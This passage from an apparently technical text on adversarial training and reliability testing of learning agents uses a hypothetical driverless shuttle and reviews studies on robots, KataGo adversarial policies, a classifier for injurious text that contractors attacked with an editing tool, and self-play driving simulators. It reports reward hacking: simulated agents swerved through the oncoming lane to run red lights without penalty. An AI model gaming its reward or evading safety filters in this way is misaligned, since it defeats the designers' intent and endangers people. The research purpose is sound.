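B would be harder to repair than A. The agent cannot see a person behind a van, so it can only learn to slow down near every parked vehicle in poor light, even though the vast majority have nobody behind them. It currently fails in every encounter of this kind, but the target allows only one failure in 600. To show that it met the target, the designers would have to stage 1,800 such encounters without a collision, and still rule out other situations that their search had missed.

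## Checking that ordinary operation has not become worse

The wet-road repair cut the shuttle's failure rate tenfold, assuming the agent drove as well as before everywhere else. That assumption is doubtful because the same weights control the agent in every situation.

### The break-even condition

Let a be the share of episodes in service that contain the hard situation or the attack. Let d be the drop in the agent's probability of failure in those episodes, and r the rise in all the others. The overall failure rate falls only if

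a × d > (1 − a) × r

On wet roads, a is 1 in 10,000 and d is 9 percentage points, so the left side is 9 in a million. If training also causes one extra collision in every 100,000 other episodes, r is 10 in a million, and the repaired agent is worse than the original.

The trade-off is different in training, where half of the episodes take place on wet roads. There, a is one half and the condition simplifies to d > r. A change that prevents nine collisions in 100 wet-road episodes and causes eight in 100 others would therefore tend to raise the average reward in training, even though the shuttle would collide about once every 12 minutes in service.

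To protect against false measurements, an agent can learn to act the same way whenever its measurements differ by less than ε. It then also stops responding to real changes of that size, such as a cyclist beginning to drift towards the shuttle.

### A robot that follows its operator

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, looked for this side effect on a real robot. They argue that an accuracy figure hides how a robot goes wrong, and they distinguish three types of error:

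- A transient error is a wrong output for one input, when the outputs for all very similar inputs are right.
- A systematic error affects every input, like steering that always pulls to the left.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, such as narrow passages, while the network does well on average elsewhere.

They also generalised adversarial training. The designer names "safety domains", which are sets of inputs with a required answer. For example, the robot must not drive forward when its laser scanner detects something within 20 centimetres ahead. Training then minimises

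average loss on the training examples + λ × average worst loss in the safety domains

where the loss measures how wrong the output is, and λ is the weight given to safety. Training continues until the worst loss in every domain is at most δ.

They prove that such a network's average loss is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them. Training stops only once the loss inside the domains is at most δ. The loss outside them is at least δ, assuming that the training loss does not fall below δ and that the network does no better on new data than in training. The proof also assumes that the domains are bounded and that no training example contradicts the required answers.

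The theorem compares two regions for one network, not that network with an ordinarily trained one, so it doesn't prove that ordinary performance got worse. A network that improved everywhere, but most inside the safety domains, would also satisfy it. Lechner and colleagues derive a result more useful to a tester by also assuming that distant examples do not affect each other and that retraining alone adds no errors. Under these assumptions, any new errors lie outside the safety domains but close to their edges.

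The robot had to follow a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognised hand gestures that switched the robot on and off, and another turned laser scans into movements. The researchers trained the gesture network against small changes in the brightness of each pixel, measured on a scale of 256 levels. They trained the movement network with three increasingly strict sets of safety domains, and in this case the method guaranteed that the network satisfied them. They then tested each version in seven scenarios.

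| Network and training | Accuracy on held-out examples | Result in the seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Movement, safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Movement, safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Movement, safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |
| Gestures, ordinary training | 98.4% | 2 gestures misread |
| Gestures, pixel changes of 1 step | 92.8% | 2 gestures misread |
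| Gestures, pixel changes of 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 gestures misread |

The ordinarily trained movement network had the best record, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. The safer versions were immune to this attack but failed at tasks such as getting through a narrow hallway. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while moving forward, close to the edge of the safety domains, as the researchers had predicted. The misread gestures were spread across the scenarios, as would be expected from transient errors.

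With only seven scenarios, the difference between completing all seven and completing five could easily be due to chance, though the fall to zero could not. The researchers also counted any incorrect manoeuvre as a failed scenario, so these results do not show how often dangerous failures occurred.

### The 2022 follow-up

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They trained 456 networks, trying larger models, vision transformers (a newer type of image network), smoother internal functions, different training settings, and a method that also disturbs the network's weights during training.

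In one task, networks steered a simulated car using camera images. Each network trained on summer and winter roads, then drove 100 runs in each of the summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Most networks trained without adversarial training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network given strong adversarial training could drive safely, even in these familiar conditions. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in the unfamiliar autumn and night conditions, especially in autumn.

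The researchers conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This claim is imprecise, because elsewhere in the paper they compare the loss with the few percentage points that the newer techniques add, not with the whole effect of adversarial training. On the gesture images, accuracy under attack rose by far more than ordinary accuracy fell.

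The break-even condition can be rearranged as a > r/(r + d). For one standard network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.5% to 68.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0%. The training would therefore reduce total errors only if an attacker altered more than a quarter of all images.

A large vision transformer trained with the weight-disturbing method did much better, scoring 88.9% on ordinary images and 89.7% under attack. The best ordinarily trained network scored 94.1% and 0.8%, so the transformer would be more accurate overall if attackers altered more than about one image in 18. The same transformer scored only 85.9% on ordinary images after ordinary training, so there was no sign that the method had reduced its accuracy on them.

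The networks in both papers learned from labelled examples, such as images that people had sorted by gesture or recordings of a human driver, rather than by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the adversary also changes which situations the agent practises. The robot results are therefore only a warning about such agents, and direct evidence has to come from other experiments.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

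The trade-off appears in reinforcement learning, especially with attacks on observations. Andam and colleagues compared six robust training methods on simulated robots. The table compares the method with the highest return in ordinary operation to the method with the highest return under the worst attack. The method that did best under the worst attack was always their own.

| Robot | Method with best ordinary return: ordinary / worst attack | Most robust method: ordinary / worst attack |
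|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

The most robust method had an ordinary return 16% to 28% lower. But all six methods were designed for robustness, so the comparison does not show how much ordinary return each one loses relative to ordinary training. More robust methods also did not always have lower ordinary returns. On Hopper, the method with the best ordinary return was the second most robust. A lower return may mean that the agent runs more slowly rather than falls more often, so r remains unknown.

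Wei and colleagues did count collisions in their left-turn experiment. Without any attack, an agent trained with DARRL, an older adversarial method, collided in 18.33% of episodes, compared with 10.83% for an agent trained by a standard algorithm. Under a weak attack, the DARRL agent collided less often than the standard one, in 51.83% of episodes compared with 56.67%. These figures give r = 7.5 and d = 4.84 percentage points, so DARRL would reduce collisions only if such attacks occurred in more than 61% of episodes. For the medium attack, the threshold is about 20%. However, the two methods may differ in other ways, and the results without an attack varied so much between training runs that the two methods' ranges overlap.

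Wei and colleagues' own agent had no collisions in tests without an attack, but that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.6%. If its rate were that high and a standard agent's were zero, it would have fewer collisions overall than the standard agent only if weak attacks occurred in more than about one episode in 130.

The results look better when the adversary controls traffic. Its scenes resemble situations on ordinary roads, so what the agent learns from them is more likely to help there. *CAT* (2023), which generates dangerous traffic against the current version of the agent, reports that crashes fell by 6.46% in recorded traffic and 15.18% in dangerous scenes. Its agent completed about as much of its routes as an ordinarily trained one, whereas attacks based on fixed rules made the agent too cautious, and it completed less of its routes.

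*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) later found larger drawbacks to the same method. The CAT agent collided in 18% of ordinary scenes, compared with 23% without adversarial training, but it drove 20% more slowly and completed 67% of its route instead of 72%. The paper's new method, which also uses a curriculum, produced the agent with the highest reward, route completion and speed in ordinary traffic.

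*LLM-attacker* (2025) uses a language model to choose which vehicles should endanger the agent. The researchers trained the agent on 385 recorded scenes and dangerous versions of them, and collisions fell by about half in both ordinary and dangerous test scenes. Mei and colleagues' curriculum also reduced crashes in both kinds of scene.

These gains are real reductions in ordinary failures, but they came from agents that crashed in roughly a fifth of ordinary scenes. Such agents still have a lot to learn about ordinary driving and can learn some of it from dangerous scenes. The shuttle's agent fails only once in a million episodes, so a test on 100 scenes could not detect even a large relative increase in its failure rate.

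The method of attack matters as well as its target. In their work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues found that when an agent was trained at one fixed attack strength, its robustness carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. When they limited each attack so that the agent could still earn a good share of its reward, it did better both under attack and without one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise reports a method that outperformed its competitors both with and without attacks on the agent's actions. In the same experiments, adding noise during training helped a four-legged robot against two adversaries but left it performing worse than an ordinarily trained robot under other disturbances.

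Ordinary operation also includes small natural changes that no adversary produced in training. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. She changed the brightness, blurred the image, or shifted or rotated it slightly. In one game, a rotation of 1.4 degrees destroyed an agent's performance. Adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable to several of these changes than ordinarily trained ones. On a shuttle, a dirty lens or a camera that has slipped in its mount would cause similar changes, and a test in clean conditions would not reveal this vulnerability.

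### Detecting the rise on the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's designers now train the agent on situation B, the person behind a parked vehicle, and its probability of failure there falls from 100% to 10%. This prevents 0.9 collisions per million episodes.

The agent has learned to brake sharply near parked vehicles in poor light. These conditions occur in 1% of episodes, and in one of every 5,000 of those, the car behind runs into the shuttle. This adds 2 collisions per million episodes.

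| Collisions per million episodes | Before training on B | After training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Person comes out from behind a vehicle | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Car behind hits the shuttle | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If the designers tested only B, they would see the attack success rate drop by nine tenths and approve the new policy, but in service the fleet would have a collision every 8 days instead of every 17.

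To check whether ordinary operation has become worse, developers need to keep the old policy and run both policies through the same ordinary situations, none of which the adversary used in training. They should also sort the collisions by type. If the old policy averages three collisions in 50 days of fleet driving and the new one about six, the difference could be chance. But if the new policy has six rear-end collisions and the old one had none, the difference is harder to attribute to chance.

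The designers can find the problem sooner by feeding recorded sensor data from ordinary driving to both policies and listing the moments when their chosen actions differ most. This takes no new driving, and here it would point to parked vehicles at dusk. Lechner and colleagues' result on where new errors occur also suggests checking such ordinary situations, which closely resemble the ones used in training. About 15,000 episodes on streets with parked vehicles at dusk would give the designers a 95% chance of seeing at least one rear-end collision, compared with 1.5 million episodes of general driving. In a simulator, the cars behind the shuttle must react to it, because a car that repeats its recorded path would hit any shuttle that slowed down enough.

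A failure predictor trained on earlier versions of the agent would probably miss the new weakness, since those versions did not brake this way. Average speed and the frequency of hard braking are better early signs, because they change in thousands of episodes before a collision occurs.

The designers reject the new policy, return to the old one and look for a gentler way to slow down. If the next attempt gains as much in B, they would need about 3.3 million ordinary episodes, or 56 days of fleet driving, without a collision outside B to show that it meets the break-even condition.

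## Attacking the trained agent again: evidence from Go and from a text filter

The shuttle's old adversary could no longer cause a collision after the wet-road repair, but the agent had trained on exactly those attacks. To find the remaining weaknesses, the designers have to freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it.

### How to run a re-test

A re-test needs the final agent, with its weights fixed, and an adversary that played no part in training it. If the designers change the agent in response to the result, the re-test has become another round of training, and the changed agent needs another re-test.

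The adversary should have as much access to the agent as possible. Ideally it has the network's weights, so that it can calculate which changes to an observation would do the most harm, but it should at least be able to run the network on any input. An attack that fails with less access is weaker evidence that the agent is robust, because a real attacker might obtain a copy of the agent. The new adversary should also control things that earlier ones did not. For the shuttle, that means pedestrians and cyclists as well as the rain and the car in front.

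The tester has to state how much computing the adversary may use. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines one kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computing per move than its opponent. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this minimum, because someone may always find another attack that needs less computing. For a win rate of 50%, the minimum is never more than the computing used to train the agent itself, because an identical agent would win half the games.

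The tester should also fix the amount of adversary training in advance, complete all of it, and then measure the adversary's success in new episodes. Adversaries can improve suddenly, so a tester who stops at the first plateau may call a weak agent robust. One of the Go adversaries described below made little progress for a few hundred days of processor time and then abruptly found a winning strategy. But a tester who continues until the attack succeeds cannot fairly compare two agents. Tseng and colleagues had no consistent stopping rule in their own training loop. They planned to train one adversary for 200 million steps, but extended the run when its win rate began to climb faster at 190 million.

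Finally, an adversary's success is evidence of a weakness in the agent only if it doesn't come from sabotaging the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which an unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's reward to zero through sabotage. We learn nothing about the agents from that result, just as we learn nothing about the shuttle when a pedestrian jumps under its wheels. In another test, an adversary that could not rely on sabotage still cut an agent's reward from 240 to 4.6.

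### The first attacks on KataGo

The most thorough re-tests so far concern Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for a recent version to play better than any human.

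In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first published in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could make only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped them predict its replies, but could not see its weights. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as they improved.

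The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced an adversary with a completely different strategy. This cyclic adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. Human amateurs beat the cyclic adversary easily, because it plays Go badly apart from this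 one trick.

### The defences and the new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings of stones, but in a different part of the board.

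Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of this training would help. One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new kind of trick. In these games, KataGo needlessly gave the "gift" adversary two stones and needed to capture one back, but the recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position. Wu added positions from this adversary and from a new cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped to zero, and the cyclic one's had dropped from 65% to 3%.

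Another cyclic adversary then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version. The final stage of the adversary's training took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. That stage started from an existing adversary, and including the existing adversary's training raises the share to 9%.

The second defence was a training loop of nine rounds. In each round, the agent played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved agent. The final agent could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the agent, which limited the number of rounds.

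The researchers suspected that KataGo's trouble with large rings might come from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they also tried replacing it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the new network. After further training, the adversary won 78%.

The table gives the results for each defence. The last column compares the computing used to train the adversary, including that used for any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing used to train the agent.

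| Agent | Adversary | Agent's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Same | same | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
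| Same | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on gift positions | newer cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Agent after nine rounds | last in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | separate cyclic, first | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same | separate cyclic, second | 512 | 91% | 9% |
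| Vision transformer | cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The share for the vision transformer is so high because that agent was trained only briefly. The further training of its adversary, not counting its earlier training, took less computing than the agent's training.

Adversarial training did make some attacks harder. The two separate adversaries, which had no access to earlier versions from the nine-round loop, did well at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games and had stopped improving. The last adversary in the loop won most of its games at that setting, so a tester with only the two separate adversaries might have concluded that the agent was safe when it searched more. A thorough re-test therefore needs several adversaries with different starting points, including one that continues from the strongest known adversary.

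The nine rounds also seem to have made the agent somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Some of those wins might come from weaknesses that the original exploits by accident, but the result is a reason to check ordinary play alongside any re-test.

Apart from the gift attack, every successful attack on the defended agents used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues note that a human can answer all of them in much the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is lost. KataGo learned from the training to handle particular rings, but not a rule that covers them all. If the shuttle's agent learned in the same way, practice with cyclists behind vans might not prepare it for children behind hedges.

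### Later results

Some newer work reports robustness without training a new adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds transformer layers to a convolutional Go network and tests it against the original cyclic adversary in 720 games, all starting from positions with a ring already on the board. The adversary succeeded in 23.9% of games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. The mixed network therefore handles known rings better, but its 23.9% may also rise with further adversary training, as the vision transformer's losses did, from 2.5% to 78%.

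Re-tests in other games have had mixed results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an existing defence in the video game StarCraft II collapsed when the attackers trained again and the density of hostile agents changed. But some of the adversarially trained agents in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* kept high scores against two kinds of trained adversary. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers of language models also specialised when trained alone, doing well mainly against the model they had trained on.

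### A filter for injurious text

The Go experiments measured how often an adversary won, but not how often the agent failed when nobody attacked it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured both for a text filter at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model added one sentence to each short story excerpt, and the filter had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. The filter is a classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent. It learns from texts labelled by people and judges one text at a time instead of acting over an episode.

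The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled texts. They then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious texts that the filter scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such texts, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave another 4,904.

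The researchers tested whether the filter had become harder to fool by measuring how long contractors took to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 minutes for the original filter to 26 minutes for the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. Texts that fooled the final filter also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that training had missed. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, which shows how much the result of a re-test depends on the attacker's skill.

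The ordinary test used 100,033 newly generated texts, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original filter missed two of them. The filter missed three after the first round of adversarial training and two after each later round. If training had halved the true miss rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen only from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test therefore cannot show whether adversarial training made the filter more reliable in ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using methods for estimating rare failure rates to find out.

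Even the original filter had a low miss rate, largely because the researchers set a very strict threshold. In the tests, it rejected any text with an injury score above about 0.2%, which included about a quarter of the harmless texts. During adversarial training, contractors had only needed to get a score below 5%. A story generator can replace a harmless sentence that the filter rejects, but a shuttle that braked in a quarter of harmless situations would be useless and probably dangerous.

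### What a found exploit shows

An exploit is a weakness that an adversary can trigger repeatedly. One view is that a single exploit within an adversary's means refutes any claim of high reliability, because people who gain from a failure will look for the exploit and use it as often as they like.

KataGo's history supports the view that a program's failure rate can rise without any change to its weights if its opponents change how they play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the cyclic attack from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used the attack against several other Go programs.

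An exploit may also be a symptom of a wider problem that causes failures without any attacker. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or it may have so many errors that a new exploit always remains. The later tests fit neither description well, because attackers kept finding exploits but nearly all belonged to one family.

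The reply to this view is that an exploit that arises in a share a of episodes, and then causes a failure with probability f, adds only a × f to the failure rate p, and nothing if nobody creates the situation. For example, a contractor could fool the final version of the text filter in 26 minutes on average, yet only 2 of 100,033 randomly generated texts were injurious and got through. The evidence from Go may also overstate the danger, because every opponent there is trying to win, while most road users are trying to avoid a collision.

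The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it depends on a reliable value for a, which is very hard to establish when the target is strict. To meet the target, an exploit that always makes the shuttle collide must arise no more than once in 600 million episodes, even if the agent never fails in any other way. Records of past traffic cannot show that the exploit will stay that rare once people know about it.

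Suppose one person a year tries an exploit against the shuttle fleet, with a 47% chance of causing a collision, the same success rate the cyclic attack had against KataGo in May 2023. The fleet drives about 22 million episodes a year, so these attempts alone would add about one collision per 47 million episodes, nearly 13 times the target rate. To stay within the target, the fleet could face at most one such attempt every 13 years.

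The first view therefore holds where strangers can reach the system, have a reason to make it fail, and can practise on it or on a copy, as with online games, public text filters and vehicles on open streets. The reply holds better for a robot in a locked factory cell or a train in a sealed tunnel, where the operator controls what enters and ordinary work does not produce the exploit. It is also stronger when the target is moderate. If a machine is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, an exploit that arises once in 100,000 hours accounts for only 1% of the allowed failures. In all these cases, the locks and access rules are part of the evidence for safety, because the low value of a depends on them.

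The shuttle's designers have to ask whether ordinary road users could create each exploit by accident. A person stepping out from behind a van clearly could, so the designers should estimate how often this happens and count the resulting collisions in p. A light pattern that someone must aim at the laser scanner is a security problem, and the designers should not assume it will stay rare.

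## Carrying the result from the simulator to the real world

The shuttle's designers do most of their searching, training and re-testing in a simulator because they need millions of episodes, many of which have to end in collisions that nobody could stage on a street. Real driving is also slow. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, took from 2019 to June 2026 to cover 436 million kilometres without a driver, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple, simulates that distance in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Nearly all very low failure rates for reinforcement learning agents therefore come from simulators, including the rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes for Uesato and colleagues' humanoid.

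### How far the two rates can differ

A run is the complete course of an episode, including the starting situation and everything the agent and the other road users do. With the policy fixed, runs follow a distribution P in the real world and another distribution Q in the simulator. If F is the set of runs that end in failure, the real failure rate is P(F) and the simulated failure rate is Q(F).

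The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of runs, A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Since F is one of these sets, it follows that

|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.001 and the agent never fails in the simulator, its real failure rate can still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Nobody can tighten this limit without knowing more about the failures, because the runs that are too rare in the simulator may be the ones where the agent fails.

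Situation B for the shuttle, where someone comes out from behind a parked vehicle in poor light, shows how this happens. Suppose the simulator is perfect except that nobody ever comes out. It is then wrong about one episode in a million, which is also the total variation distance. After the wet-road repair, the agent never fails in this simulator, but on the street it fails once in a million episodes, 600 times as often as the target allows.

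For this bound alone to support the target, the distance would have to be below 1 in 600 million. If the simulator's prediction of each step is off by at most η in total variation, the errors can add up to as much as T × η over an episode of T steps. At ten steps a second, a one-minute episode has 600 steps, so η would have to be below 1 in 360 billion.

The designers could look for events missing from the simulator by comparing it with real driving, but this could take as much driving as testing the agent directly. If a missing event occurs once in 600 million episodes, they would need 1.8 billion real episodes, or 30 million hours, to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

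In practice, the distance is probably close to 1 for any simulator of traffic, since a slight error in tyre grip is enough to make most simulated runs distinguishable from real ones. The failure rates may still be similar. A usable argument therefore has to concern the failing runs in particular. Suppose no failing run is more than k times as likely in reality as in the simulator, except for a set of runs whose total real probability is δ. Then

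P(F) ≤ k × Q(F) + δ

If k is 5 and δ is 1 in 1.2 billion, a simulated failure rate of 1 in 6 billion is low enough for the shuttle. The designers can support a value for k by measuring the brakes, the road surface and people's walking speeds. They can also lower k by making dangerous events more common in the simulator than on the street.

The difficult part is δ, which covers whatever the simulator leaves out. More simulated episodes give no information about it. The designers have to limit it through real driving, analysis of what can happen on the route, or changes to the route. If the shuttle uses only streets without parked vehicles, for example, situation B can no longer occur.

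### Gigaflow and self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used the Gigaflow simulator to apply this to driving. They used no recordings of human drivers and wrote no scenarios, so the difficult situations came from the other simulated road users.

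Each simulated world contained up to 150 agents on one of eight maps, which the program stretched, skewed or mirrored at random. One network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent had its own destination and mix of rewards for making progress, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying signals, so some drove cautiously, many were willing to run red lights, and a few drove against traffic. An agent observed its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their destinations or driving styles, so it had to cope with careless drivers without knowing which ones they were.

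In self-play, unlike in the adversarial traffic training of Mei and colleagues, no agent earned a reward for causing a crash. Like that training, though, self-play concentrated learning on difficult moments. Once the agents could drive, most steps went about as expected and taught them little, so the training program discarded up to 80% of the steps. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

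Gigaflow's trained agents averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an incident as a collision or a departure from the road. The distance and time imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres an hour, the same as the shuttle's, which makes the two easy to compare. Gigaflow's agents had one incident in about 153,000 hours. The shuttle's original agent had incidents 92 times as often, but Gigaflow's rate is still 65 times the shuttle's target.

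The test was also easier than the training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, let the agents act more often, and set every road user to put safety first. The last change probably matters a great deal, because when Sisask and colleagues trained similar agents, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with very little incentive to avoid crashing, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a driver. The figure of 3 million kilometres therefore applies only to simulated traffic in which everyone drives carefully and has learned the same habits.

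### Performance among unfamiliar drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested their agent in simulators that other groups had built. One of them, Waymax, starts from recorded street scenes and controls the other cars with a simple driving formula. The agent collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. After reviewing these collisions, the researchers attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the other cars and 41.7% to scenes that began with the agent's vehicle already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. They considered only five collisions both avoidable and the agent's fault.

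At about nine seconds a scene, the whole test covers about 110 hours of driving. Five collisions would be one every 22 hours, about 7,000 times the rate of incidents in self-play. This ratio isn't an exact measure of the loss from one simulator to another, because the scenes are not a random sample of driving. But it shows that a rate from self-play is a poor guide to the rate in traffic that behaves differently. The count of five also depends on the researchers' own judgement of their agent's collisions. If all 187 counted, the rate would be 1.7 an hour.

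Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the same effect on 10,000 scenes kept out of training. In each scene, they ran their agents once among copies of themselves and once among replayed human drivers. They also trained some agents to stay close to the behaviour in a small sample of human driving.

| Human driving used in training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | Of these scenes, agent at fault |
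|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of all scenes. Agents that had practised with 30 hours of human driving data almost never collided with copies of themselves, but they caused a collision in 0.8% of scenes with replayed human drivers. The replayed drivers could not react to the agents, so in that respect the test is harsher than a real street. Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions to a third, so part of the gap between the two tests came from driving habits that people don't share.

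Longer training may not remove this gap. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), agents trained for up to 100 billion steps still performed differently in self-play than in formula-driven traffic. According to the paper, Gigaflow's varied driving styles helped its agents generalise.

Varying the driving style doesn't add events that are missing from the simulator. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing simulator from the company Applied Intuition, lists what Gigaflow lacks: building sites, groups of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb, and pedestrians who cross where they shouldn't. Gigaflow also uses the same equations of motion for every kind of road user. These omissions all belong in δ. For the shuttle, the main danger is parked cars with people behind them.

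### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for a real vehicle in their city. They used a different simulator, PufferDrive, and trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They used two networks, one similar to Gigaflow's but with a memory added, and the other a transformer.

They then tested both networks on Waymax and on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several standard sets of routes. CARLA's driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of the route an agent completes with penalties for violations.

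| Test | Tartu, network like Gigaflow's | Tartu, transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA testing routes, share completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| LAV routes, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Despite its low driving score, Tartu's transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians on CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow's agent did. It lost most of its points at traffic lights and stop signs.

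Traffic lights in the training simulator were coloured lines across the road, and an agent lost reward if it crossed a red one. But each line covered only the lane that led into the junction. Some agents learned to swerve round the line through the oncoming lane and cross the junction on red without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected.

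The other 84% came mainly from a difference in definitions. These agents had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which was allowed in training but counted as a violation in CARLA. The bound above assumes that both worlds use the same set F of failures. Here the sets differed, so the measured rates would have differed even if every run had been equally likely in both simulators.

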